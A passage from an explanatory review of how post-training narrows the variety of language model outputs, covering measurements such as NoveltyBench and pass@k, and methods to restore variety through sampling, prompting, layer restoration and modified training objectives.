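| Gemma 2 27B | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers but had low utility, as defenders of narrowing would expect. It is harder for them to explain why Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of all 20 models, ahead of much larger ones that write better single answers.

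Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written, and their answers as a group were more varied than those of most of the models. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its published answers. But one person would probably name the same car each time too. A consistent recommendation is a problem mainly when millions of people receive the same one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that users may want a model to have a consistent opinion, and that their benchmark doesn't measure how much variety users want.

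Jiang and colleagues gave each model 100 requests, collecting 50 answers to each. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen even wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise phone cases.

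Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7, which is at least as high as the lower end of that range between models. In their reanalysis of answers from 43 of the models, 20 to 32 percent of pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. So some convergence remains after allowing for the shared topic and format, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

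They also tested 15 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests for metaphors about twelve topics. Average similarity within a model was 0.805, so the newer generation had not become noticeably more varied. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the metaphors about time, which was one of the least varied topics. On average, the most common idea for a topic accounted for 48 percent of the answers that a judge model could classify, which is still a lot of repetition for a creative task. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human metaphors for comparison but stopped because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

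These similarity scores don't show that instruction training caused the repetition. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether it comes from pretraining data, alignment, memorisation or contamination with other models' text. NoveltyBench includes no base models. Larger models in the same family often gave fewer distinct answers, but their post-training may also have differed. Comparisons of base and tuned versions, such as Sorensen and colleagues' count of distinct valid answers to chat requests, are better evidence of the cause.

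One experiment in *Artificial Hivemind* bears on training. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from reward models. The two agreed less on answers that people had rated as similarly good. If a reward model scores equally good answers differently, training on its scores will favour some of them even though they are no better, as the formula for the KL-penalised optimum predicts. But correlations usually fall when the ratings cover a narrower range, even if the reward model's errors stay the same size, so the drop alone doesn't show that reward models are worse at judging these answers.

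### Writing and brainstorming with a model

A model that gives everyone the same good idea may serve each person well, but the group ends up with fewer different ideas. Skobelev, Fithian and Han summarise two early experiments that illustrate this conflict. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but also made the stories more similar. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) had people brainstorm with ChatGPT or with another creativity tool. ChatGPT users produced more ideas and described them in more detail, but their ideas differed less from one person to the next.

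These comparisons measure the effect of using an AI product, so they provide little evidence about the effect of instruction training. Padmakumar and He (2023) came closer to isolating that effect. Shypula and colleagues report that, in that study, essays people wrote with an RLHF model were less varied, as measured by embeddings, than essays they wrote with a base model. A tuned model could have this effect by suggesting similar text to everyone. It could also write better suggestions, so that people keep more of them, which could make the essays more alike even if both models' suggestions were equally varied.

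Some newer work also finds convergence. Among the studies that Jain and colleagues cite, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) report that AI suggestions make writing more Western in style and less culturally nuanced. Moon and colleagues (2025) found that college admissions essays from the language-model era are strikingly alike despite their varied vocabulary. The evidence from these essays is observational, so other changes over the same years could have contributed.

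The results are mixed. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) ran a large experiment in which people saw ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before writing their own. Heavy exposure to ChatGPT's ideas made the collection of ideas more varied but did not make individual ideas more creative. The results may differ because seeing a few unfamiliar ideas is different from having a model write the text. None of these experiments used the models of late 2026.

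### Repeated attempts at mathematics and code

A user with a way to check answers, such as a set of tests for a program, can ask for many attempts and keep one that works. But more attempts won't help if the model makes the same wrong assumption every time.

Training can therefore improve a model's first attempt but reduce its chance of solving a problem over many attempts. The made-up figures below show the chance of solving an easy and a hard problem in one attempt, and the average score over both problems with one attempt and with 256.

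| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 99% | 0.01% | 49.5% | 51% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues reported a reversal of this kind in several families of models, on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better with one attempt or a few, but their base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The base models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, could teach new ways of reasoning.

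*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result consistent with that exception. After SFT on solutions from other models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama solved 77 percent of the problems in a standard mathematics test within 64 attempts, up from 57 percent. SFT can evidently improve the results of repeated sampling even if it narrows the range of answers to other requests.

Later researchers have questioned both the measurements and the conclusion about RLVR. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) explains that a crossing of two pass@k curves needs a joint statistical test, because the scores for different numbers of attempts are calculated from the same answers. A tight length limit can also create a false crossing or hide a real one, because base models tend to write longer or less focused solutions and more of them get cut off.

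Lucky guesses are another problem when only the final answer counts. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition that researchers often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A set of 256 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer about 23 percent of the time. A base model that succeeds after many attempts has therefore not necessarily found a valid solution. Guessing is much less of a concern for programs that have to pass several tests.

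The strongest reply to Yue and colleagues is that a model can gain new abilities even when the total number of problems it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts as training went on. The model began solving some new problems and stopped solving others, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. Some of these changes could be luck, because a problem that the model solves on average once in 500 attempts will go unsolved in about 60 percent of tests with 256 attempts.

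A second experiment in the same study is less open to that objection. The researchers grouped training problems by how many of eight attempts had succeeded, and trained on one group at a time. After training on problems with no successes, the model could solve more problems within 256 attempts than the base model could, on both benchmarks. Training on problems it already solved more often could lower that number. On this evidence, RLVR can extend what a model can do, and much of the loss comes from continuing to train on problems it can already solve.

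*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) is less hopeful, arguing that every gain in a model's success rate with one attempt lowers its success rate with many. This can't be true for a single problem, because if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises whenever p does. The loss has to come from other problems on which training lowers p. The paper also cites work by Liu and colleagues, who argue that longer reinforcement learning can keep the trained model ahead even with many attempts.

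*AGPO* (2026) suggests why p might fall on some problems. Raising the probability of a correct solution that the model has sampled takes probability from all the others, including correct ones it has not yet sampled. An ideal KL-penalised optimum would leave the relative odds of correct solutions unchanged, so this loss arises during training, much like the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe.

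The lost variety matters less to someone who has to check the answers by hand. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use to that person, and the tuned model's better first answer is worth more. Developers, however, need varied attempts during training. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, so if all eight attempts at a problem contain the same mistake, every reward is equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

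## Getting variety from a finished model

Most people who want more varied answers can't retrain a model, but they can change how they sample from it or what the prompt asks for. If the weights are public, they can also change those.

### Temperature and truncation

Raising the temperature is the usual first attempt. A temperature of T divides the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities by T. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to sample from stated distributions, they found gaps of 3.75 to more than 16 nats between the model's two most likely answers. A gap of 14 nats makes one answer e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times as likely as the other. A 70/30 split between them would require a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 16.5. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, at which the less likely answer would appear about once in 1,100 draws. Even with the 3.75-nat gap, a 70/30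 split would require a temperature of 4.4.

A temperature of 16.5 would also ruin the text, because it makes every other token more likely. Suppose the model is choosing between A and B, and 100,000 other tokens each have a log-probability 30 nats below the favourite's. At temperature 1 they would almost never appear. At 16.5 each would be about 16 percent as likely as the favourite, and with so many of them, A or B would come up only about once in 11,000 draws.

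Truncation rules such as top-p guard against this. Another rule, min-p, keeps only tokens that are at least a set fraction as likely as the most likely one. These rules can make a higher temperature usable, but on their own they only narrow the distribution, because they don't change the relative odds of the tokens they keep. With a 14-nat gap, min-p at 0.1 would discard the rarer answer even at temperature 2.

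Raising the temperature helps when the gaps are smaller. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) raised it from 1 to 1.5 for three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using min-p at 0.1. They asked questions with many right answers, such as the name of a US national park, 128 times each. Llama 3.1 8B gave 33 percent of the known answers, up from 20 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy. The average distance in meaning between its poems rose only from 0.144 to 0.170. In simulated surveys by Jang and colleagues, a temperature of 1.5 reduced the error by 0.015, while rewording the questions and reordering the options reduced it by 0.112.

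Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) kept every sampling setting at its default in *Flipping Against All Odds* because most users don't adjust these settings and often can't.

### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling changes the request instead. Zhang and colleagues published a prompt that tells the model to write five possible responses to each query, each with a numeric probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. A second version has the model sample from the tails of the distribution, with every probability below 0.10. The user then makes an ordinary request, such as a short story about a bear.

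Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. It answers a request for a joke with one well-worn joke, but a request for a distribution of jokes with a range of them. Their proof takes the extreme case of a model that always gives the same reply to a given prompt. If that reply lists answers with probabilities, and a program picks one according to those probabilities, the user still gets varied answers. If the probabilities also match the base model's, the answers follow the base model's distribution.

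A list can match the base model's distribution exactly only if it contains every possible answer, which five stories can't do, and the stated probabilities are right. The proof therefore shows only that the format could convey that distribution. Its conclusion that a plain list can give an even spread at best depends on the assumption that all the answers on a list are different. A list that repeats common answers can also convey proportions, as GPT-4o's lists of twenty draws did.

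The best evidence that the probabilities carry information comes from a test using US states. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large collection of web text, and asked two models to list all the states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten replies, the stated probabilities had a KL divergence of 0.12 to 0.13 from the web frequencies, compared with 0.44 for an even spread. States are a much easier case than stories, since a model can list all fifty and the web provides a frequency for each.

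### Whether it does better than a plain list

Verbalized sampling asks the model for several answers and for their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also tested asking for a plain list of answers, so the effects of the two requests can be separated. The table shows averages over the models in each test. The first three rows give the average distance in meaning between answers, as a percentage of the maximum.

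| Test | One answer per request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Variety of stories | 22.3% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Variety of jokes | 30.0% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Known answers covered in 100 attempts | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Distance from people's donations (lower is better) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Divergence from a fair die (lower is better) | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
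| Maths score after training on generated problems | 30.6% | 34.3% | 36.1% |

Most of the gain in variety usually comes from asking for a list. The list accounts for about 95 percent of the gain on questions with many right answers and about 85 percent on jokes. The probabilities add more for poems and stories.

Human ratings of the stories showed a different pattern. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), raters gave DeepSeek-R1's stories 2.74 when each came from a separate request, 2.76 when they came from a plain list and 3.06 with verbalized sampling. By these ratings, the list alone barely increased the variety of plots. For jokes, the ratings agreed with the embedding results. The list raised the score from 1.83 to 2.93, and verbalized sampling raised it to 3.01. Each comparison used one model and ten topics, so the result for stories needs repeating.

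The donation test simulated conversations in which one person asks another to give part of a small payment to charity. The score is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations. In the version shown, the model chose how many candidate replies to write at each turn, and a program picked one uniformly at random. Another version, which requested five replies and picked one using the model's stated probabilities, did somewhat worse, at 0.25. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the real conversations scored 0.12.

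In the last test, two models wrote 1,000 competition problems with each method, and Zhang and colleagues trained three smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 32.8 percent on three mathematics benchmarks before this training. Training on problems written one at a time lowered that average, while training on the more varied sets raised it.

### What the lists are samples from

The five answers in a verbalized sampling reply are not independent draws. The model writes them as one long text and, like the tuned models that listed random numbers for West and Potts, tends not to repeat its earlier entries. The die result can't show this dependence because it covers only overall frequencies. A model that always listed five different faces could match a fair die's frequencies, even though five fair rolls are all different only about 9 percent of the time.

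To draw one answer from the stated distribution, a program has to pick at random, weighting each answer by its probability. In the tests of writing and open questions, Zhang and colleagues used every answer on the list and ignored the probabilities. In the tail version, the probabilities can't describe a complete distribution, because five numbers below 0.10 add up to less than 0.5. There, asking for probabilities probably prompts the model to give less typical answers. Asking for a "percentage" or a "confidence" also increased variety, and lowering the threshold in the prompt increased it further.

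For population estimates, the useful part of the output is the numbers the model gives. Jang and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between verbalized sampling and their own prompt, which asks the model to describe the population's survey answers.

### Model size, quality and cost

Zhang and colleagues report that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Among the writing tasks, their detailed results support this only for poems. With the basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 14.8 points on poems and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 6.2, but GPT-4.1 gained less than GPT-4.1 mini. On stories and jokes, neither larger model gained more than its smaller version.

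Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the writing. Average quality fell from 61.9 to 61.0 for poems and from 59.7 to 56.5 for stories, about the same as with a plain list. Llama 3.1 70B's scores fell six to seven points for both poems and stories. For poems, asking for reasoning before the list raised average variety to 25.8 percent and quality to 64.7.

The method showed little sign of harming accuracy or the refusal of harmful requests. On 300 factual questions, the model's top-ranked answer was right 33 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for an ordinary request. Six models refused 97.5 percent of 353 harmful requests, compared with 98.2 percent when asked in the ordinary way.

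The cost per answer is similar, but someone who wants one story has to wait for and pay for five. Longer lists give more variety but lower quality, so Zhang and colleagues usually spread the answers over several requests.

### Verbalized rejection sampling

Someone who needs a biased coin flip can't settle for a varied list. Xiao and colleagues adapted rejection sampling, a standard statistical method that draws from an easy distribution and discards some of the draws to match a harder one. For a coin that should land heads 30 percent of the time, the procedure is:

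1. A program outside the model flips a fair coin.
2. The prompt describes the target coin and the fair coin, gives the result of the flip and asks the model to reason and then accept or reject it.
3. If the model accepts, the result counts. If it rejects, the program flips again.

The model should accept every tail and 43 percent of heads (0.3/0.7). Out of 100 flips, about 50 tails and 21 heads would survive, which is the right proportion. If the model accepts at the right rates, the average number of requests per accepted flip is 1.4 in this example and at most 2 for any target.

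Xiao and colleagues tested 101 coins, with probabilities from 0 to 1, and collected 100 flips of each. Llama 3.1 70B had an average error of 0.20 with a direct request, which fell to 0.06. Even a perfect sampler would have an average error of about 0.03 because of chance. GPT-4.1-nano improved least of the four models, from about 0.21 to 0.11.

This works even though the model still has to accept heads at random 43 percent of the time, and it makes random choices badly. It works partly because the fair coin now supplies much of the randomness. The model also makes few mistakes when it should always accept. In the example, a model that accepts 53 percent of heads instead of 43 produces heads 35 percent of the time instead of 30, so an error of 10 points shrinks to about 5. When the target is a fair coin, the model only has to accept every flip and contributes no randomness.

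The prompt seems to help too, though Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why. When they always presented the same flip, so that the program supplied no randomness, the average error was still only 0.12. The model often calculated the acceptance probability incorrectly. Instructions that corrected its arithmetic raised the error to 0.18 in the same-flip test and from 0.06 to 0.07 in the full procedure.

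The method doesn't work if the model's decisions never vary. If the model always accepts heads in the 30 percent example, heads come up half the time, an error of 0.2. If it always rejects them, heads never come up and the error is 0.3, the same as for a model that always answers "tails". In 2026, Foster found that some models nearly always chose the more likely of two letters, so they might gain little from the method. The improvement was also smaller on a harder task, giving the number of heads in five flips, where Llama's average error fell from 0.37 to 0.25.

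Xiao and colleagues agree that an ordinary random number generator is better when one is available. They see their method as a way to study what a model can do in words alone, and as an option for systems that can't run code.

### Putting the randomness in the prompt

A simpler approach is to put a random seed in the prompt. A program draws a number between 0 and 1 and tells the model to choose A if the number is below 0.7 and B otherwise. The model then only has to follow a rule, which GPT-4o and Foster's models could already do.

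A story has no such rule, so the seed has to change the content. A program might pick a profession, a place and an unwelcome discovery from three lists and require the model to use them in the story. Three lists of 50 entries give 125,000 combinations. Zhang, Wang and Soh cite work by Ge and colleagues (2024) that uses a billion personas to generate training data. A seed unrelated to the content probably has very little effect, since changes to spacing and punctuation barely affected the survey answers that Jang and colleagues collected.

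Seeds add almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but the user has to write the lists, and the variety comes as much from those lists as from the model. A model given 125,000 combinations may still end every story the same way. The user also gives up some control, because the seeds may call for a story about a lighthouse keeper when the user wanted one about a bear.

### Selective layer restoration

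Zhang, Wang and Soh change the model itself, without any training. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a tuned model has the same layers as its base model, but with different weights. Their method, selective layer restoration, replaces one continuous block of the tuned model's layers with the same layers from the base model. The resulting model is the same size as the tuned one and takes no more compute to run.

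To choose the block, they used 40 requests for a random digit or letter within a stated range. The first token gives the whole answer, so they could read its probabilities without drawing samples. They tried every possible block, which took 30 to 60 minutes on one GPU, and measured the share of probability on valid answers and the entropy among those answers. Among the blocks that kept at least 90 percent of the tuned model's probability on valid answers, they chose the one with the highest entropy. With layers numbered from 0, the chosen blocks were layers 12 to 17 for Llama 3.1 8B, 12 to 27 for Qwen2.5 7B and 17 to 27 for Gemma 2 9B.

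The blocks also worked on tasks that had not been used to choose them. Across poems, stories and jokes, the average distance in meaning between answers rose by 42.5 percent and quality fell by 2.1 percent. One figure in that average is doubtful, because the published diversity scores for Qwen's poems and stories are identical. Averaging all the weights of the base and tuned models raised variety less (27.3 percent) and reduced quality more (6 percent).

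The questions with many right answers allow a direct comparison with the other methods. These are the shares of known answers that appeared in 128 attempts:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 20% | 9% | 10% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 33% | 12% | 17% |
| Verbalized sampling, four answers per request | 37% | 25% | 19% |
| Layer restoration | 46% | 23% | 31% |
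| Layer restoration and temperature 1.5 | 62% | 41% | 51% |
| Layer restoration and verbalized sampling | 64% | 32% | 36% |

Temperature adds much more variety after restoration than before it, as expected if the base layers reduce the gaps between answers. With restoration alone, at least 97 percent of answers remained correct. The lowest figure for any combination of methods was 92 percent, in one that included verbalized sampling.

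The mathematics results are harder to interpret. For each model, Zhang, Wang and Soh picked 100 school problems that the tuned version had got wrong at temperature 0. Restoration raised Gemma's success rate from 1 to 21 percent with one attempt and from 26 to 84 percent with 64 attempts. But a different model of equal ability would also tend to do better than the tuned model on these problems, because they were chosen from the ones the tuned model got wrong. The researchers did not test the problems that the tuned models had solved, where restoration might have caused new mistakes.

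They also tested whether the block's position matters by restoring the same number of layers at the start or end of the stack. Restoring the earliest layers had almost no effect on variety. Restoring the last layers increased variety less than the chosen block did in Llama and Gemma, and reduced accuracy more. Qwen has 28 layers, so its chosen block, layers 12 to 27, is already the last 16, and the two versions should be the same model. But the reported accuracy is 98 percent for one and 70 percent for the other, so one of the blocks was probably misreported.

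The method needs the weights of both the base and the tuned model, so it can't be used with most commercial products. Zhang, Wang and Soh tested only small models and did not test whether the altered model still refuses harmful requests.

### Whether the variety is still there

Karouzos and colleagues concluded from the Olmo 3 checkpoints that nothing done when the model answers can reverse the narrowing. But the only such change they tested was suppressing the written reasoning, which gives little evidence about other prompts.

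Zhang and colleagues tested other prompts on the checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The base model's poems had an average distance of 45 percent. With ordinary requests, this fell to 21 percent after SFT and 11 percent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 percent after every stage. DPO had therefore narrowed the range of poems the model gave in response to ordinary requests without removing its ability to write different ones.

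Even verbalized sampling recovered only part of the lost variety, leaving the model about 15 points below its base. Some of that gap may be incoherent text that isn't worth recovering, and some may be real variety that SFT made hard to reach with any prompt.

Layer restoration is weaker evidence that variety survives in the tuned model, because it brings back base-model weights that post-training had changed. The added variety could come from those restored layers, though the result does show that the remaining tuned layers can still produce good answers alongside them. Verbalized sampling doesn't change the weights, so the extra poems must have come from what the tuned model could already write.

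## Changing the training to keep variety

A prompt can only bring out variety that the tuned model still has, but developers can also change the training itself. Researchers have tried choosing different preference pairs, altering the reward, specifying the distribution that the model should match, and preserving variety during supervised fine-tuning.

### Different preference pairs

Developers commonly build a DPO training pair by drawing a pool of answers to a prompt, scoring them with a reward model, and pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss and changes only how it picks the pairs. Its method, DivPO, puts the answers that score close to the highest in one bucket and those that score close to the lowest in another. A threshold ρ sets how close, as a percentage of the range of scores.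 DivPO then uses the rarest answer in the top bucket as the preferred answer and the most common answer in the bottom bucket as the rejected one.

Suppose a model's answers to a request for a metaphor have these probabilities and scores (all made up):

| Answer | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | 45% | 0.90 |
| Time is a thief | 25% | 0.86 |
| Time is a candle in a draughty hall | 2% | 0.78 |
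| Time is a long road | 7% | 0.55 |
| Time is time | 20% | 0.20 |
| Time clock the of | 1% | 0.10 |

The scores span 0.80, so a ρ of 20 percent puts everything above 0.74 in the top bucket and everything below 0.26 in the bottom one. DPO would train the model to prefer the river to the jumbled words, although the model already writes about rivers nearly half the time and almost never produces the jumble. DivPO would train it to prefer the candle to "Time is time". At a ρ of zero, both methods use the same pair.

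Lanchantin and colleagues first tested DivPO on a single prompt, which asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so DivPO trained the model to favor rare valid answers over common ones. They also added pairs of valid and invalid answers to teach the format. To measure variety, they drew 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid answers.

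| Model | Different values per valid answer | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before this training | 24% | 46% |
| After DPO | 9% | 100% |
| After DivPO | 54% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 100% |

The 10,000 people GPT-4o generated had only 38 different occupations. DivPO's gain over the original Llama is probably larger than the table suggests, because the original gave fewer than half as many valid answers, and the share of distinct answers tends to fall as answers accumulate. But the model was trained and tested on the same prompt, so we can't tell from this result whether it became more varied on other prompts.

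In a second test, the models received new story titles and listed five words that might appear in each story. With ρ at 30 percent, DivPO's lists contained 75 percent more different words than DPO's, and their average quality score was 6 percent lower. A Llama model without this training then turned the lists into one-paragraph stories. With ρ at 10 percent, the stories from DivPO's lists used 4 percent more different words than those from DPO's lists, at almost the same quality. With ρ at 50 percent, they used 30 percent more, but their quality fell below that of stories from the original model's lists. These measures of variety only count words, so Gwern's complaint about varied wording and identical plots still applies.

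### Rewards that stop favouring the common answer

GX-Chen and colleagues started from their formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, in which equally rewarded answers keep the odds they had in the reference model. Their fix, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), gives a bonus to good answers that the reference model rarely produces. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers above it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z, and every good answer y gets the reward

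r(z) + λ log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)].

In the formula for the optimum, this bonus cancels the factor π_ref(y), so all the good answers become equally likely. In the earlier example, the reference model solved a problem by a common method 45 percent of the time and by a rare one 3 percent of the time. With λ at 0.1, the common method keeps its reward of 1 and the rare one gets 1 + 0.1 × ln 15, or about 1.27. The extra reward exactly offsets the 15-fold difference in starting probability.

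Sinha and colleagues address a different cause, the feedback that makes common answers gain probability faster than rare ones. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the current samples. Suppose 12 of 16 samples give correct answer A and 4 give correct answer B. Each A gets a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B gets 1/0.25, or 4. GRPO subtracts the average reward, which is 2, so the update makes A less likely and B more likely. When the samples split evenly, every reward is 2, so the update favors neither answer.

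The two methods give different results only when some good answers are better than others. The next table shows the shares of the common and the rare method after training has removed the wrong answers, which get no reward.

| Training | Rewards 1 and 1 | Rewards 1 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, λ = 0.1 | 94/6 | 99/1 |
| MARA, λ = 0.1, threshold 0.7 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | 50/50 | 56/44 |

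Under inverse probability scaling, the stable distribution is proportional to reward, so many mediocre answers can together take most of the probability. If a prompt has one excellent answer with a reward of 1 and a hundred dull ones with a reward of 0.1 each, the excellent answer gets only 9 percent of the probability. MARA avoids this if the threshold excludes the dull answers, but it treats an answer just above the threshold the same as the best one. If the reward model mistakenly scores some odd text above the threshold, MARA will favour that text because it is rare.

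GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split and followed the format just as reliably. Most of the ordinary runs settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, but some didn't. The formula for the optimum can't explain a run that reversed the starting preference, so the results also support Sinha and colleagues' view that the path of training matters.

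The evidence on ordinary chat is weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on real user requests and tested it on a separate set. A second reward model, not used in training, scored MARA's answers higher than GRPO's. The average number of distinct answers was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO, 4.14 after MARA with the usual reverse KL penalty, and 4.62 after MARA with a forward KL penalty. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the forward version shows a noticeable gain. The average distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.220 to 0.193 under both GRPO and forward MARA.

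One reason may be that MARA evens out the probabilities of texts, and the same idea can be written as many different texts. If a model can phrase the river metaphor acceptably in ten thousand ways and the candle metaphor in a hundred, giving each text equal probability still means the model uses the river metaphor about 99 percent of the time.

Inverse probability scaling has a related problem because it relies on counting how often each answer occurs. In a group of 16 poems, every text is usually different, so each has a share of 1/16, and dividing by that share changes nothing unless someone first groups similar poems. In mathematics, the outcome is the final answer, so two different proofs of the same result count as one outcome. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the counts become noisy when there are many possible answers.

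They therefore tested it mainly on puzzles with a complete list of valid answers, such as all the block structures that match a view from above. The trained models' samples covered 90 percent of the valid structures, compared with 32 percent after ordinary GRPO. On puzzles about cause and effect, the figures were 44 and 16 percent. The gain varied irregularly with the settings. With the same limit on how far the scaling could raise a reward, coverage of the cause-and-effect puzzles was 44 percent with groups of 16, 26 percent with groups of 32 and 42 percent with groups of 64.

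Both teams also applied their methods to REINVENT, an existing reinforcement learning system for designing drug molecules. MARA found slightly more good molecules, but their overall structures were no more varied. Sinha and colleagues report much larger gains, including 1,478 good molecules on a task where plain REINVENT found one. Much of this improvement may come from a weak baseline. On the task of the same name, GX-Chen and colleagues' plain REINVENT needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find 100 good molecules, while Sinha and colleagues' plain REINVENT did not find 100 in 5,000.

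### Training on answers that vary

Spectrum Tuning, from Sorensen and colleagues, replaces instruction training with supervised training on tasks that have no single right answer. It uses part of their Spectrum Suite, which includes survey responses, poems in a fixed form and draws from random distributions. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by many answers from the same source, in random order. The model is trained to predict only the answers.

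For the first answer, the model has only the description, so it does best by matching the spread of the real answers. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones, for example to infer a survey respondent's views. A fifth of the sequences leave out the description. The model trains on the data only once, because repetition would let it memorise particular answers.

The test tasks came from different data sources. Given only a task description, the new models produced an average of 36.7 different valid answers in 100 attempts, about three times as many as the developers' tuned versions and six times as many as the base models. When the prompt also included three examples, the new models averaged 49.2, only slightly more than the base models' 44.2. The main benefit is therefore that people no longer need to write examples to get varied, usable answers. The new models also matched target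 distributions better than their base models did in 10 of 21 comparisons, and worse in one.

When Sorensen and colleagues trained the model only on the first answer in each sequence, as in ordinary SFT, it did just as well with a bare description (37.9 valid answers) but worse with three examples and no description (33.0 instead of 42.1). So SFT on varied data was enough for one-line requests. When they started from the tuned models instead of the base models, the count of valid answers was 33.4, so most of the variety on these tasks could be trained back in after ordinary post-training.

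The method still takes the embeddings of two or three formatting tokens from the instruction-tuned models. When Sorensen and colleagues used random values instead, the count fell from 36.7 to 21.0.

### Training a model to draw from a stated distribution

Arabi and colleagues wanted a model to follow whatever distribution the prompt states. This is difficult for reinforcement learning because only a group of coin flips, not a single flip, can be checked against the target. If GRPO gives every flip the group's overall score, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing.

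Their solution, the witness advantage, scores each answer by whether its outcome is too common or too rare among the others:

A = 2 × (target probability of the outcome − its share of the other answers).

Suppose a model is simulating a coin that should land heads 30 percent of the time, and 6 of its 11 answers are heads. For each heads answer, 5 of the other 10 answers are also heads, so it scores 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4. Each tails answer scores 2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.6. The update makes tails more likely, and it shrinks as the shares approach the target. Arabi and colleagues prove that the expected update reduces the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the target, apart from a small bias when GRPO subtracts the group average.

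The size of the score matters as well as its sign. Training on the sign alone worked as well as training on the full score for most distributions, but it failed on those with many rare outcomes. In a group of 64 answers, an outcome that should occur once in a thousand draws looks too rare whenever no other answer contains it, so the model learns to produce it about ten times too often.

The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80 distributions for about an hour on one GPU, then tested it on five kinds of distribution it had not seen. The error is the total variation distance (TV) beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. MMLU tests knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions with checkable formats.

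| Method | Error on new kinds | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 58% | 51% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.48 | 58% | 51% |
| Supervised training on the probabilities | 0.41 | 48% | 28% |
| Witness advantage | 0.38 | 58% | 53% |

Supervised training came closer to the target than the witness advantage on the kinds of distribution used in training, but it seriously damaged the model's other abilities, which the witness advantage left almost unchanged. The witness advantage still had a large error on new kinds of distribution, and even on a familiar kind its relative error could be large. For the coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, it cut the probability of heads to 4 percent, eight times the target.

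### Setting a mix of views

Dierking and colleagues, whose one-sided training made models hard to steer, also propose a way to maximise reward without losing the less favoured view. A developer chooses a target mix of views, q. If p is the mix in the model's answers, training maximises

expected reward − λ KL(π‖π_ref) − μ KL(p‖q),

where μ is the weight of the new penalty. They prove that, at the optimum, the new penalty changes only how often each view appears. Within a view, the answers keep the relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF would give them.

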